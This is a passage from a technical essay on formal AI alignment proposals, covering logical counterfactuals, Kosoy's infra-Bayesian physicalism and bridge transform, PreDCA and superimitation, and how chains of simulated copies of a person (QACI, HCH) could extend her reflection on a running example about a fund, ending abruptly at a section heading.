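The choice of program also affects what changes along with Ana when the designers suppose a false output. In a variation on the example, Ana really receives the fund question and replies "equal shares" at 17:00. The company's model, which runs the same program as Ana, predicted this reply at 11:00, and Ben acted on the prediction at noon.

| | Prediction at 11:00 | Ben at noon | Ana's reply at 17:00 |
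|---|---|---|---|
| What really happens | Equal shares | Reserves half the fund | Equal shares |
| Surgery on Ana's body just before she replies | Equal shares | Reserves half the fund | Everything to the present |
| H has a different output | Everything to the present | Spends the whole fund | Everything to the present |

Surgery on Ana's body has no effect on a model that made its prediction six hours earlier. A different output for H changes the prediction and everything that follows from it, including events before Ana replies. Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that all instances of a function "counterfactually co-vary". If the goal judges Ana's values by the consequences of her choice, she is responsible for one message under surgery but for the fund under the logical counterfactual.

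Soares and Fallenstein defend the logical version with an example in which two identical programs must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If one program treats the other's choice as fixed, defecting always looks better by 1. But identical programs can't make different choices, so either both get 2 or both get 1, and cooperating is better.

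A real predictive model would not be identical to Ana, and it is unclear how similar it has to be. MacAskill points out that someone could predict choices only from knowing that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. Such a predictor does not run anything like the person's program, so its prediction would presumably stay fixed in the counterfactual. A model trained on Ana's emails falls between this predictor and an exact copy of her. MacAskill objects that at some point on this scale, a tiny physical change in the predictor would have to reverse the verdict.

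The answer also depends on how much detail the designers put into H. Schwarz imagines someone deciding whether to have a child, whose father once faced the same choice and used the same decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having a child, this person might never have been born. If the designers describe Ana's program as "divide things equally among everyone affected", millions of people may run it, possibly including whoever set up the fund, and a different output would change what all of them do. If they describe it neuron by neuron, even the company's model probably doesn't run it.

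## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the person's alternative policies

Functional decision theory relies on a graph of what depends on Ana's program, and nobody knows how to find that graph. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, tries to get similar information from the AI's beliefs. It defines what it means for the universe to run a program, so an AI could look for Ana among the running programs instead of locating her file or fitting a model to scans of her brain. Kosoy's alignment proposals then consider, without putting a new question to Ana, what would have happened if she had followed a different policy. A policy is a rule that gives her action after every possible history of observations.

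### Beliefs about mathematics and physics together

A computational universe is a list that gives an output for every program under consideration. Most of these lists contain mistakes. For example, one list may give 63 as the value of 7 × 9 while another gives 16, and an AI that has not done the multiplication can consider both. Γ is the set of all such lists. Φ is the set of physical states that a hypothesis allows, where a state can be a complete history of the world.

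A hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about pairs (y, x), where y is a list from Γ and x is a state from Φ. Suppose Ana actually receives the fund question. If a list has her program returning "equal shares", the states paired with it will mostly have those words in her outbox.

A Bayesian would represent this belief by one probability distribution over the pairs. Kosoy and Appel use a set of distributions with no weighting among them, which represents Knightian uncertainty. For example, someone might know only that a bent coin lands heads between 40% and 60% of the time. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each action by the distribution in its set that is worst for that action, so if losing a bet costs 1, it expects to lose 0.6 whichever side of this coin it bets on. The upper probability of an event is the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives it.

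The weights in a distribution may also add up to less than one. The set must contain every mixture of its members and every distribution obtained by reducing their weights. Missing weight counts as zero loss, which causes a problem later.

Values in this framework depend on which programs the universe runs and what they output. One hypothesis may describe the world as particles and another as fields, so a goal about particles would have no meaning under the field hypothesis, but Γ is the same under every hypothesis. An agent that wanted diamonds would care about programs that simulate the physics used to define a diamond. The designers still have to write that definition, but they don't have to rewrite it for every theory of physics.

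### The bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel add a third item, α, to each pair to specify which programs are running. This item is a set of lists that represents everything the physical world reveals about the outputs of programs. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, uses 7 × 9 as an example. If every list in α gives 63, the universe has run the multiplication. If the lists disagree, nothing in the physical world depends on the answer, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

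The bridge transform takes a belief Θ about pairs (y, x) and returns a belief Br(Θ) about triples (y, α, x). A distribution θ over triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples where y ∈ α. The true list has to be one of the lists that the physical world leaves open.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the following result belongs to Θ. Replace y with s(y) in every triple, leave α and x alone, delete the triples where s(y) is not in α, and then drop α from the rest.

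In symbols, the second condition is

pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ.

Here (s × id)∗ moves the weight from y to s(y), χ deletes the triples that break the first condition, and pr drops α. The idea is that if the physical world contains no information about a program's output, changing that output while leaving the physical world as it is should still give something the hypothesis allows.

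Kosoy and Appel defend this definition mainly by the mathematical properties that follow from it. Szűcs, who applies the framework to quantum theory in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, finds the use of every possible function s concise but not fully principled. A function can scramble the outputs of unrelated programs, and it is hard to see why that should affect whether one of them is running.

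### One program with two outputs

The simplest case has one program, here Ana's response to the fund question, and two physical states. Ben either reserves half the fund or spends it all. The AI has complete Knightian uncertainty about her output, but it knows how likely Ben is to do each thing given what she replies:

| Output of Ana's program | Ben reserves half | Ben spends everything |
|---|---|---|
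| 0 ("equal shares") | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 ("everything to the present") | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The total variation distance between the two rows is half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7.

If the universe is not running the program, α contains both outputs, and the second condition lets us switch the output without changing what Ben does. The weight on "not run, and Ben reserves half" therefore can't exceed 0.2, the most that output 1 allows, and the weight on "not run, and Ben spends everything" can't exceed 0.1, the most that output 0 allows. So the upper probability that the program is not run is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is one minus the total variation distance. A distribution with output 0 can reach this limit by putting the remaining 0.7 on the case where Ben reserves half and α contains only output 0.

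The AI can conclude that the probability that the universe runs Ana's program is at least 0.7. A more detailed description of the world could raise that figure. If Φ also recorded the contents of her outbox, which always match the output, the two rows would not overlap and the program would certainly be running. But the upper probability that a program is running is always 1, however detailed the description, because, as Szűcs explains, one can always extend the physical model with another copy of the program somewhere.

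The AI also has to apply the transform to each hypothesis before averaging them, as Kosoy and Appel do. Suppose a lamp on Ben's desk shows Ana's reply. Under one hypothesis green means "equal shares", and under another red does. In either case the lamp reveals her output, so the upper probability that her program is not run is 0. If the AI first merged the two hypotheses with equal weights, each reply would produce each colour half the time, and the upper probability of "not run" would rise to 1.

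### Why one probability distribution is not enough

Kosoy says that under ordinary Bayesian beliefs, the bridge transform would imply that more or less every program is always running. For example, suppose there is only one program, and the AI is certain that its output is 0. If the program were not running, switching the output to 1 would have to give something that Θ allows, but Θ gives no weight to output 1. So the transform implies that the program is running, even if nothing in the physical world depends on it.

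A Bayesian who gives each output a probability of 50% does little better. If a complete distribution, one whose weights sum to one, puts some weight on "not run, output 1", switching every output to 0 adds that weight to the 50% already on output 0. The Bayesian's single distribution allows no more than 50% there, so the program runs in every complete distribution in the transform. Under Knightian uncertainty, the set also contains a distribution with all its weight on output 0, so the switch is allowed.

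The AI can therefore tell whether the universe runs a program only if it treats the program's output as uncertain. This is awkward when the AI already knows the output. For example, the universe counts as running 2 + 2 everywhere, because nobody is uncertain about the answer.

### Naive and fair counterfactuals

To suppose that an agent follows a policy π, the AI keeps only the distributions in Br(Θ) that give all their weight to cases consistent with π, and takes the worst expected loss among them. This would also fail with a single distribution. If a Bayesian AI gave one of its own policies a probability of 1%, at most 1% of the weight would remain. Missing weight counts as no loss, so if the worst loss is 1, the policy's expected loss could be at most 0.01, and the AI would prefer whichever policy it thought it was least likely to follow.

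Kosoy and Appel define "consistent with π" in two ways. Suppose that at noon Ana either reads about pensions or asks Ben for advice, and at 17:00 she sends one of two replies. A policy specifies her choice at noon and the reply she would send after each option, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies.

The naive counterfactual requires her program to follow π on every possible history. This treats all eight policies as different, including two that differ only in what she would have said after asking Ben, even though she reads about pensions under both.

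The fair counterfactual requires her program to follow π only on real histories. A history is real if, according to every list in α, her program made each of the earlier choices in it, and the history fits the outputs in y, which means no computer in it has displayed a wrong answer. If Ana reads about pensions, a history in which she asked Ben is not real, so her policy for that history makes no difference. The eight policies therefore reduce to four.

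The two definitions give different results if somebody runs Ana's program with a false memory. Suppose the company's model simulates her as though she had asked Ben, when she really read about pensions. If the AI supposes that she follows a different policy, the simulation's reply changes to match under the naive definition but stays the same under the fair one.

Kosoy and Appel prefer the fair version because an agent must trust its memory to learn. An agent responsible for copies with fake memories could never be sure that its memories were evidence about anything. Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative, and their only result in its favour is that it doesn't depend on what a policy does after choices it would never make. In the quantum setting, Szűcs proves the same theorems with either definition, though some of the numbers differ.

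### Finding the people who could have prevented the AI

Kosoy's 2022 proposal, PreDCA, applies such counterfactuals to humans. Let G be the AI's program and H another agent's. H is a precursor of G if there is a policy such that the universe would not have run G if H had followed it. If Ana has to approve the AI's launch, she is a precursor, because she could have followed a policy of refusing. The definition uses the bridge transform both to find the agents that exist and to check whether G still runs. Kosoy's outline doesn't specify whether the counterfactual about H is naive or fair.

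The alternative policy can be one that H would never have considered. Ben could have cut the power cable, so he is a precursor even if he has never thought of sabotage. Ana's great-grandmother is also a precursor, because she could have had no children. Kosoy accepts that the definition may cover every human who has ever lived, and possibly some earlier hominids. The AI would then have to separate the humans from the other precursors, discard hypotheses that contain hostile precursors, and combine the humans' utility functions. Kosoy suggests using a rough model of the human brain to recognise humans, but has no concrete plan for this step. It needs knowledge from outside computer science.

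She later proposed a way to find one particular user. Her measure of how much one agent affects another is the mutual information between the first agent's actions and the second's observations when the first acts at random for a while. Mutual information is the number of bits that either reveals about the other. If the AI displays a random 20-bit code, Ana sees all 20 bits, Ben might see 10 over her shoulder, and a stranger in another country sees none. The same test can measure who affects the AI. If Ana reads the code and types a response within ten seconds, she completes a very short loop of influence. Anyone further away takes longer, so the user is roughly the precursor with the shortest loop.

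The precursor condition prevents the AI from creating a new agent, placing it right beside itself, and treating it as the user. An agent that exists only because of what the AI does can't have prevented the AI from existing, so Kosoy's definition does not detect it. For the same reason, if the AI changed Ana's personality, the goal would still depend on Ana as she was before the change.

### When the AI is certain that Ana launched it

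Kosoy found a problem with this definition in the most obvious case, where it is certain under Θ that Ana launches the AI. Her program then returns "launch" in every distribution in Θ. To suppose that she cancels, the AI keeps only the distributions that give all their weight to "cancel", and the only one that qualifies has no weight anywhere. This leaves an empty hypothesis, with no world in which to check whether G runs. Recognising Ana as a precursor therefore becomes harder as the AI gets better evidence that she launched it.

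Kosoy calls these "hard" counterfactuals. They work when the AI has Knightian uncertainty about the thing it supposes, which is reasonable for the AI's own future actions but often not for Ana's past ones. She considers several reasons why the problem might not matter. A hypothesis that states exactly what Ana does may need a longer description, so a simplicity prior might give it little weight. Ana's decision might also depend on what she expects the AI to do. Since the AI is uncertain about its own policy, it would then be uncertain about her decision too, and the definition would work.

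Leaving Ana's decision completely open doesn't help, because an infra-Bayesian AI prepares for the worst case. Under a hypothesis where she might refuse to launch the AI whatever its policy, and where a world without the AI is the worst case, its choice of policy makes no difference. It would therefore choose its actions as if that hypothesis were false.

"Soft" counterfactuals are Kosoy's proposed solution. A coarsening of Θ is a less specific hypothesis that allows everything Θ allows and more besides. The AI takes all the coarsenings of Θ in its simplicity prior, including Θ itself, applies the counterfactual to the whole collection, and rescales what is left so that it is a complete belief again. With invented weights, the result might look like this:

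| Hypothesis | Prior weight | What remains if Ana cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Ana certainly launches the AI | 1/2 | Nothing |
| Ana's decision is open, and nobody else can launch it | 1/8 | A world without the AI |
| Ana's decision is open, and Ben launches it if she cancels | 1/1,024 | A world with the AI |

After rescaling, the world without the AI has 128/129 of the remaining weight, or about 99%, so Ana counts as a precursor for practical purposes. But this result comes from the prior, since the AI never observes what would have happened if she had cancelled. If a world with Ben as a reliable backup were simpler to describe, Ana would no longer count as one. Backtracking had the same weakness, because its results depended on how the modeller weighted histories that never took place.

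Kosoy also sketches a definition of causation that doesn't require supposing a choice the person didn't make. The AI first uses the bridge transform to work out whether G runs. It then treats that fact as the physical state and applies the transform again to see which programs' outputs the fact reveals. Those programs are the causes. But if the hypothesis is certain of Ana's choice, this definition would seem to fail in the opposite direction, by counting too many causes. The transform counts any program whose output is certain as running, so both Ana and a program that computes 2 + 2 would be causes of the AI's existence.

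### Comparing Ana's policy with random alternatives

The second counterfactual about humans in PreDCA serves to infer what they want. For a candidate utility function U, the AI imagines that Ana's program followed a policy chosen at random from some distribution, and calculates how likely that policy is to do at least as well by U as her real policy does. Her score is

g(U) = −log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well as Ana's by U].

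If she makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, there are 2^20 possible policies. If 1,024 of them do at least as well as hers by U, the probability is 2^10/2^20 and g(U) is 10 bits. A high score means she would be unlikely to serve U so well by accident.

Any behaviour would get a high score under a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour, so the inference also penalises complexity. The probability that Ana has utility function U is proportional to

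2^(g(U) − K(U)),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. The difference g(U) − K(U) also measures how much a program resembles an agent at all. A table is perfect at being exactly where it is, but it takes a long description to specify a goal that only this table achieves.

Here the AI needs to know what would have happened if Ana had acted differently. In the earlier case, the reply "everything to the present" would have earned her a promotion. Her actual reply, "equal shares", lowers g for a utility function that depends only on her career, because many random policies would have served her career better.

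A reader of Leake's summary of PreDCA pointed out that the result depends heavily on how the random policies are drawn. The invented figures below show the problem. In them, Ana makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the shortest program that produces all of them is 300 bits long. The "copy Ana" utility function gives 1 to anything that behaves exactly as she does and 0 to everything else.

| Utility function | K(U) | g − K if every policy is equally likely | g − K if simpler policies are likelier |
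|---|---|---|---|
| "Treat generations fairly" | 50 | 600 − 50 = 550 | 120 − 50 = 70 |
| "Copy Ana" | 300 | 1,000 − 300 = 700 | 300 − 300 = 0 |

If all policies are equally likely, a random one matches Ana's 1,000 decisions with a probability of 1 in 2^1,000, and "copy Ana" wins easily. The AI would conclude that she values only behaving as she does. With a simplicity prior over policies, a random one matches hers with a probability of about 1 in 2^300, so the gain from rewarding her exact behaviour only offsets the length of the description. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior, which answers this form of the objection but doesn't show that the winning function will be the one Ana would recognise as hers.

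Kosoy argues that this method doesn't assume people are perfectly rational, since a finite g allows for mistakes. She concedes that this makes the utility function somewhat ambiguous. If Ana often puts off saving for her pension, she may care little about her old age or may be bad at acting on her plans. If the two explanations' scores differ by a few bits, the inference favours one by a small factor. Kosoy suspects that the AI could settle such cases arbitrarily or cautiously. That seems too optimistic for the fund, because whether Ana cares little about her old age or fails to act on her plans is close to the question the designers want answered.

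### What replaces the question

PreDCA takes Ana's values from the program she was before the AI existed and applies them to the fund, so nobody has to define a world in which her file had different contents. The AI might reserve half the fund even if Ana would have replied "everything to the present", provided it attributed that reply to her misreading the question.

The unasked question still has some effect, however. Ana's score depends on how well her whole policy would do across the worlds in the prior, and that policy includes her response to the fund question. Many programs still match her behaviour, and as far as the physical evidence shows, the universe runs them all. In Leake's account of the proposal, the AI chooses the one with the highest g(U) − K(U). This favours a version of Ana whose unobserved replies are more consistent with her other choices than the real Ana's might be.

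Ana's policy can also include more than her visible behaviour. Kosoy and Appel's agents have access to a computer, which Kosoy calls the envelope, and their policies cover which programs they run on it as well as what they do in the world. She compares this to an agent's conscious thoughts. If some of Ana's thinking counts as running programs, the AI could distinguish a reply she reasoned her way to from the same reply given carelessly. It would still need a rule for which events in her brain count.

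### The monotonicity problem

The bridge transform can show that the universe must be running a given program, but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for an AI that prepares for the worst, this makes every loss function give the same results as a monotone one, under which running more programs never makes things worse.

Suppose two lives might exist, one happy and one full of suffering. Ana might assign the losses in the middle column. To find the loss that the framework effectively uses, take the highest of Ana's losses among all the cases where at least the same lives run:

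| Lives that the universe runs | Loss Ana might assign | Loss the framework uses |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Only the happy life | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Only the suffering life | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ana prefers an empty world to one that contains only suffering, but the framework scores them equally. The AI can never rule out that the suffering life is running in some detail of physics it hasn't described, so preventing that life doesn't raise its score. In general, the destruction of everything is the worst outcome, and adding a separate world, however terrible, is never bad. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself are never harmful.

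People do not seem to have values like this. Kosoy and Appel offered several possible responses, including that humans are not perfect physicalists, that the formalism is wrong, and that people should accept the odd consequences. Kosoy later called this mismatch the strongest objection to the framework. It is especially serious for a proposal that serves Ana's inferred values, because the AI would be indifferent to some of what she most wants to avoid.

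Kosoy eventually removed monotonicity by changing what counts as a valid hypothesis, and Ogren sets out the mathematics. A hypothesis is now a belief directly about pairs (y, α), with no physical states. It must meet two requirements similar to those of the bridge transform: y must belong to α, and the AI can't be confident of a program's output unless the program runs. If a hypothesis gives weight to a case where the physical world leaves three lists open and one of them is true, it must also allow for each of the other two being true.

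To derive such a hypothesis from physics, Ogren defines a conservative bridge transform and renames the original one "liberal". The conservative version keeps only the distributions in Br(Θ) that are maximal in the information order, meaning α can't be made any larger. It then adds the variants that come from switching outputs within α, along with the usual mixtures and reductions. Kosoy interprets this intuitively to mean that a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

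Suppose Ben reserves half the fund with probability 0.9 whatever Ana's program outputs, and Φ describes nothing else. Under the liberal transform, the upper probability that her program is running is 1. Under the conservative transform it is 0, because nothing in the description depends on her output. An AI using the conservative version can therefore give Ana's values credit for preventing a life of suffering.

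The drawback of the conservative transform is that a crude description can be wrong about which programs are running. If the description leaves out a data centre that simulates Ana, the AI will believe that her program isn't running, and a fuller description will contradict that belief. Under the liberal transform, more detail could only narrow the AI's beliefs. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in their first account and worried that it would harm learning for this reason. Kosoy still thinks that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't. The conservative transform lets the AI believe that a program isn't running without giving it a way to check.

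### From PreDCA to superimitation

Kosoy rebuilt the proposal around a single user in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The new name, Physicalist Superimitation, comes from the idea of an AI that takes another agent's policy and pursues that agent's goals much more effectively.

| | PreDCA (2022) | Physicalist Superimitation (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the AI serves | The human precursors | One user |
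| How it finds them | They could have stopped the AI from existing | They have a short causal loop with the AI early in its history |
| What it infers | Their utility functions | The user's utility function and, in a fuller version, the user's beliefs |
| Hypotheses that point to different people | Combine the utility functions or hold a vote | Maximise the average, or bargain between the possible users |

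In the simplest set-up, the AI starts in a room with Ana, who sees everything it displays while it watches her through a camera. For each hypothesis, the AI identifies all the agents, picks out the user as the one who sees its display and whom it sees through the camera, and infers her utility function. It discards hypotheses with no user or more than one. Kosoy warns that the room must contain no other agents and that the threshold for counting as an agent must be right, or the AI might serve a fly.

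The precursor test is not among these steps, so the AI no longer has to suppose that Ana refused to launch it. Counterfactuals about her remain in the causal loop, which depends on how each agent's possible actions affect what the other observes, and in the inference of her values, which compares her policy with alternatives. The AI imitates Ana only as she was before it began to influence her, so it has no incentive to change her. Because she is a program, her past self still has a complete policy. If several programs are equivalent descriptions of her, Kosoy would probably choose the simplest, whereas Leake described PreDCA as choosing the most agent-like.

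Kosoy hopes that the same method can determine the boundary between Ana and her environment. Her inputs could be the light on her retina or the electrical signals at the edge of her cortex, and the AI would adopt whichever boundary makes the enclosed computations look most like an agent. The designers would then not have to choose the boundary themselves, but nobody knows which boundary this would produce for a human.

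The inferred beliefs matter because Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it maximises the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. The AI starts from Ana's beliefs and adds its own evidence, so it can know far more than she does. But it has to work out how much of her behaviour comes from what she wants and how much from what she believes. Ana might give the whole fund to people alive today because she cares only about them, or because she believes that later generations will be rich anyway. If the AI had evidence that later generations would be poor, it would reserve money for them if it had inferred the second explanation, but not if it had inferred the first.

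By 2026 Kosoy had renamed the proposal "computational superimitation" and the underlying framework "formal computational realism". Her notes on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* keep the same steps for identifying the user and inferring the user's values, but the mathematics beneath those steps has changed. In 2023, Kosoy needed either a reason why considered human values would be monotone or a way to treat Ana as a different kind of agent from the AI. She now regards the monotonicity problem as solved and thinks no such reason is necessary.

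Inferring values has been less successful. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, given the same beliefs, the functions essentially agree near every possible history. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though another version might hold. The conjecture also assumed an ideal agent whose policy is fully known, but Ana is not ideal and her policy is not fully known. If two utility functions fit her policy, one favouring equal shares and the other favouring the present, the choice between them can depend on the description lengths, which in turn depend on the language the designers choose for measuring simplicity.

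## What it means to give the person more time

Kosoy's proposals infer Ana's values from who she already is, so they don't need to give her more time to think. QACI and Christiano's 2012 construction do, because she might favour present people after an hour with the fund question and future people after a year. A year of thinking could mean living through a real year, thinking very fast for a day, or repeating the same day 365 times while leaving herself notes, and she may reach a different answer in each case.

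### More time is only part of the aspiration

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the best-known statement of what extra reflection is for. He wanted a powerful AI to do what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. These conditions have different effects, as two examples of knowing more and thinking longer show. In the first, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, which is actually in box B. He would ask for box B if he knew this, but he couldn't work it out by thinking longer. In the second, someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a much simpler method with an extra week of thought.

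Only the banana case is about time, and even there Yudkowsky counts thinking smarter with more neurons as part of "thought faster". The condition about growing up together rules out the person someone would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell, since people predictably influence one another. A designer who gives Ana a year alone to think about the fund question therefore meets the condition about thinking faster but breaks the one about growing up together.

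### Four ways to add a year

| Method | Ana's age, health and memory | Company and outside events | What the designers must model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the deadline to next year | She ages, may fall ill, and remembers the year | Ben and everyone else carry on and react to her | The whole world for a year |
| Slow the world around her | She ages a year between 09:00 and 17:00 | Ben barely moves | A boundary where the speed of time changes |
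| Run a model of her for a year or a century | The designers choose whether she ages, and her memories build up | Only what the setting contains | Ana in conditions nobody has recorded |
| Chain 365 one-day copies | All three reset every morning | The same office on the same date | One day, for a huge range of possible files |

Moving the deadline is the simplest change to define, since only the time at which the formula reads the reply changes. Ana keeps her friends and her library. However, other things might also happen in that year, and somebody might launch a dangerous AI before she replies. Leake lists protection against this as an unsolved problem even for intervals of about a week.

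Slowing the world is hard to specify in physical terms, even though it seems to change only how much time Ana has. To fit a year into eight hours, she has to run 1,095 times faster than her surroundings. If only her body speeds up, green light from her screen has a wavelength of about half a millimetre by her own clock, and she can't see it. She also needs about a thousand meals. The designers would have to speed up the lamp, the laptop, the air and a supply of food as well, which amounts to putting her in a sealed room for a year.

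Running a model of Ana for centuries avoids the physics, but relies on predictions far beyond what the recordings cover. The chain needs only predictions of a single day, which is a large advantage if the model is reliable for an afternoon but doubtful for a decade. The date also stays the same however many links there are, so nobody else's AI project gets further than it could in a day.

### A chain of identical mornings

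Leake's original version of the chain is a loop. The formula puts an opening request in Ana's file, and she works on it until the interval ends. The formula then puts her reply in the file of another Ana, who starts from the same morning and doesn't remember writing it. The loop ends when a reply begins with an agreed phrase, such as "okay, i'm done for sure:", followed by the function that scores the AI's actions.

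Leake and Persson's version needs no separate loop because each of Ana's replies is a mathematical function that can make another query. The formula gives this function the original random file, the two observations, the hypothesis about the universe and the location of the question, so that the next query goes to the same Ana in the same candidate universe. The chain ends when a reply produces a scoring function without making another query.

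Ana can also put a calculation in her reply and have the result sent to the next copy. The calculation could take longer than the age of the universe, because it is part of a definition and nobody has to run it. Human attention is therefore the scarce resource. Suppose the file holds one gigabyte. Leake and Persson provisionally reserve 2^31 bits of each reply for the signature, which leaves about 730 megabytes for content. At 250 words a minute, Ana can read about 120,000 words in eight hours, which is less than one megabyte. If each copy adds 2,000 words of notes, reading the notes from 60 links takes a whole day. From then on, the project depends on summaries, and no copy can check more than a small part of what the others did.

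Whatever Ana doesn't write down is lost. If she spends a day learning to read pension accounts, the next copy gets her notes but not her fluency. If a talk with Ben shakes her confidence, the next copy reads "Ben had doubts" but may not feel them. But the reset also removes boredom, loneliness and resentment, which might distort the judgment of someone who really spent a year on one question. It also lets every copy put a new argument to a Ben who has never heard the earlier ones, and record how he reacts.

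### Copies that consult copies

Christiano had already described a branching version. *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine, so Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it the best way he knew to specify a person's enlightened judgment precisely, but admitted that it had plenty of problems.

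In HCH, copies return their answers to the person who asked, whereas in QACI's loop each copy passes the work on to the next. One reader pointed out that whenever Hugh consults the machine, HCH has to freeze time for him until all the copies below him have finished. Hugh therefore remembers why he asked, but a QACI user knows the reason for a question only if her predecessor wrote it down.

Another reader asked how the process ends. If Hugh always passes on the question unchanged, there is an infinite chain of people who do no work. A third reader suggested that Hugh should answer whatever he can and divide the rest into smaller questions. To prove a theorem, he might ask for three lemmas, and the copy working on the first lemma might ask for three simpler ones. The process ends if every question is smaller than the one it came from.

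Without such a rule, HCH may not have a unique answer. Suppose Ana's policy is to send the fund question to the machine and repeat its answer. If the machine returns "equal shares", she gives that answer too, which satisfies the definition. "Everything to the present" satisfies it equally well. If her policy is to give the opposite of the machine's answer, no answer satisfies it. A reader raised the more worrying possibility of an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that there is a whole class of solutions when the questions don't get smaller, and that the designers must exclude the bad ones.

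The same reader asked what HCH could achieve if each person had one day and ten queries, with ten levels of people. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that the group could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass around references to information they hadn't read. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

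Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Christiano's plan to build capable AI systems out of many weaker agents. In a critique published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he describes copies of a smart agent that each know little mathematics and run for at most a day, and doubts that together they could learn the subject. A mathematician develops her understanding over years and could write down only part of it. The objection is weaker for the fund than for mathematics, because much of what Ana needs is a list of considerations and her reaction to each, and she can react to a clear paragraph in minutes. The objection matters more if a good answer requires skills she lacks, such as judging economic forecasts.

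Longer intervals would help her learn, but they would also bring back the risk of illness and outside events, and the need to predict her further ahead. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* complains more generally that each reply to an objection seems to make some other difficulty worse, and that no single set of choices makes the whole scheme work. Designers of a chain can answer this complaint only by committing to one interval and defending it.

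### How errors build up

Suppose each link has a 0.999 probability of preserving the intended project, independently of the others, and nothing repairs a failure. The project then has about a 69% chance of surviving 365 links and about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 links, each link would need a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, gives a similar example for AI systems, in which a 1% chance of failure per decision becomes 9.6% over ten decisions if any one failure ruins the result.

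A failure here could be an accident, such as Ana being hit by a truck before she replies. Leake proposes arranging the queries in a graph with many parallel copies, so that later ones can ignore a missing or incoherent reply and work from the others. Suppose each stage has three copies, and the next three follow whatever at least two of them preserved. The probability that a stage fails is then about 3 × 0.001², or 3 in a million, and the chance of surviving 1,000 stages rises from 37% to 99.7%.

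Later copies can also repair damage. If each Ana receives the original question word for word, she can compare it with what her predecessors were doing. If a project has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each link, and a 10% chance of recovering once it has gone wrong, then in the long run it is on course 0.1/(0.1 + 0.001) of the time, or about 99%, however long the chain is. The 37% estimate is therefore much too pessimistic whenever a fresh reader with the original question can see the errors.

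Copies of one person, however, don't fail independently. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano supposes that he might wake up one day in a million with an urge to watch the world burn. A large group of his copies could outvote the one who did, but he notes that this wouldn't work in some situations. An argument in the file that would mislead Ana would mislead every copy who reads it that morning. If a tenth of the failures in the three-copy graph affect all three copies at once, the chance of surviving 1,000 stages falls from 99.7% to about 90%, and adding more copies hardly improves it.

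A long chain may even favour such arguments, because a note that makes its readers pass it on will spread whether or not it is true. A character in Leake's dialogue raises this worry along with the truck, but parallel copies deal much better with the truck than with persuasive notes. Ana could have some copies work without seeing the main notes, then compare their conclusions with those of the rest. This would show whether a persuasive text was causing the result, but not whether the text was right.

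The formula can make mistakes too. If each Ana's reply started a new search for the question's location, and each search had a 90% chance of finding the right one, only 35% of ten-link chains would be right throughout. This is why Leake passes the location along, so that the chain takes that risk only once and stays at 90%. But the formula still searches for a new reply at every link, and its bias toward early replies may multiply along the chain. If replying after one hour instead of eight multiplies a reply's weight by 64 each day, a chain of ten one-hour replies has about 10^18 times the weight of a chain of ten eight-hour replies. Extra links would then give more influence to Anas who hardly thought, unless the designers fix the time at which she replies.

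### When to stop

Letting Ana declare that she has finished seems to respect her judgment better than setting a deadline, and it fits another of Yudkowsky's conditions, that the process should extrapolate people in the way they would wish. But the rule lets any single day's copy end the process, so it tends to select the most confident Ana, who may not be the wisest. If each copy has a 1% chance of declaring a bad answer final, fewer than 3% of chains get through a year without this happening.

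Requiring several copies to approve the final answer would catch careless declarations. If three checkers each had an independent 1% chance of approving a bad answer, only one in a million bad answers would get past all three. But the checkers share Ana's blind spots, so some should start from the best objections to the answer rather than the case for it.

A fixed number of links avoids overconfidence but can cut Ana off at an arbitrary point. Suppose she is contrarian, and whenever she reads a case for one side she finds the case for the other more convincing. Her answer after 365 links would be the opposite of her answer after 366. With no deadline she might never finish, and the goal would have no value. If each file fully determines the next, an endless chain must eventually repeat a file and then loop, because there are only finitely many files of a given length. But there are about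 2^(8 billion) possible one-gigabyte files, so this guarantee is of no practical use.

The final answer doesn't have to settle every moral question. Leake expects a reasonable user to ask for a future in which people can keep reflecting and choosing for themselves. Ana could stop once she was confident that some of the fund should be kept for later decisions, even if she hadn't decided how to divide it. This makes it somewhat less important to get the stopping rule right, though keeping money back is itself a decision that disadvantages anyone who needs it now.

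### Whether her answer settles

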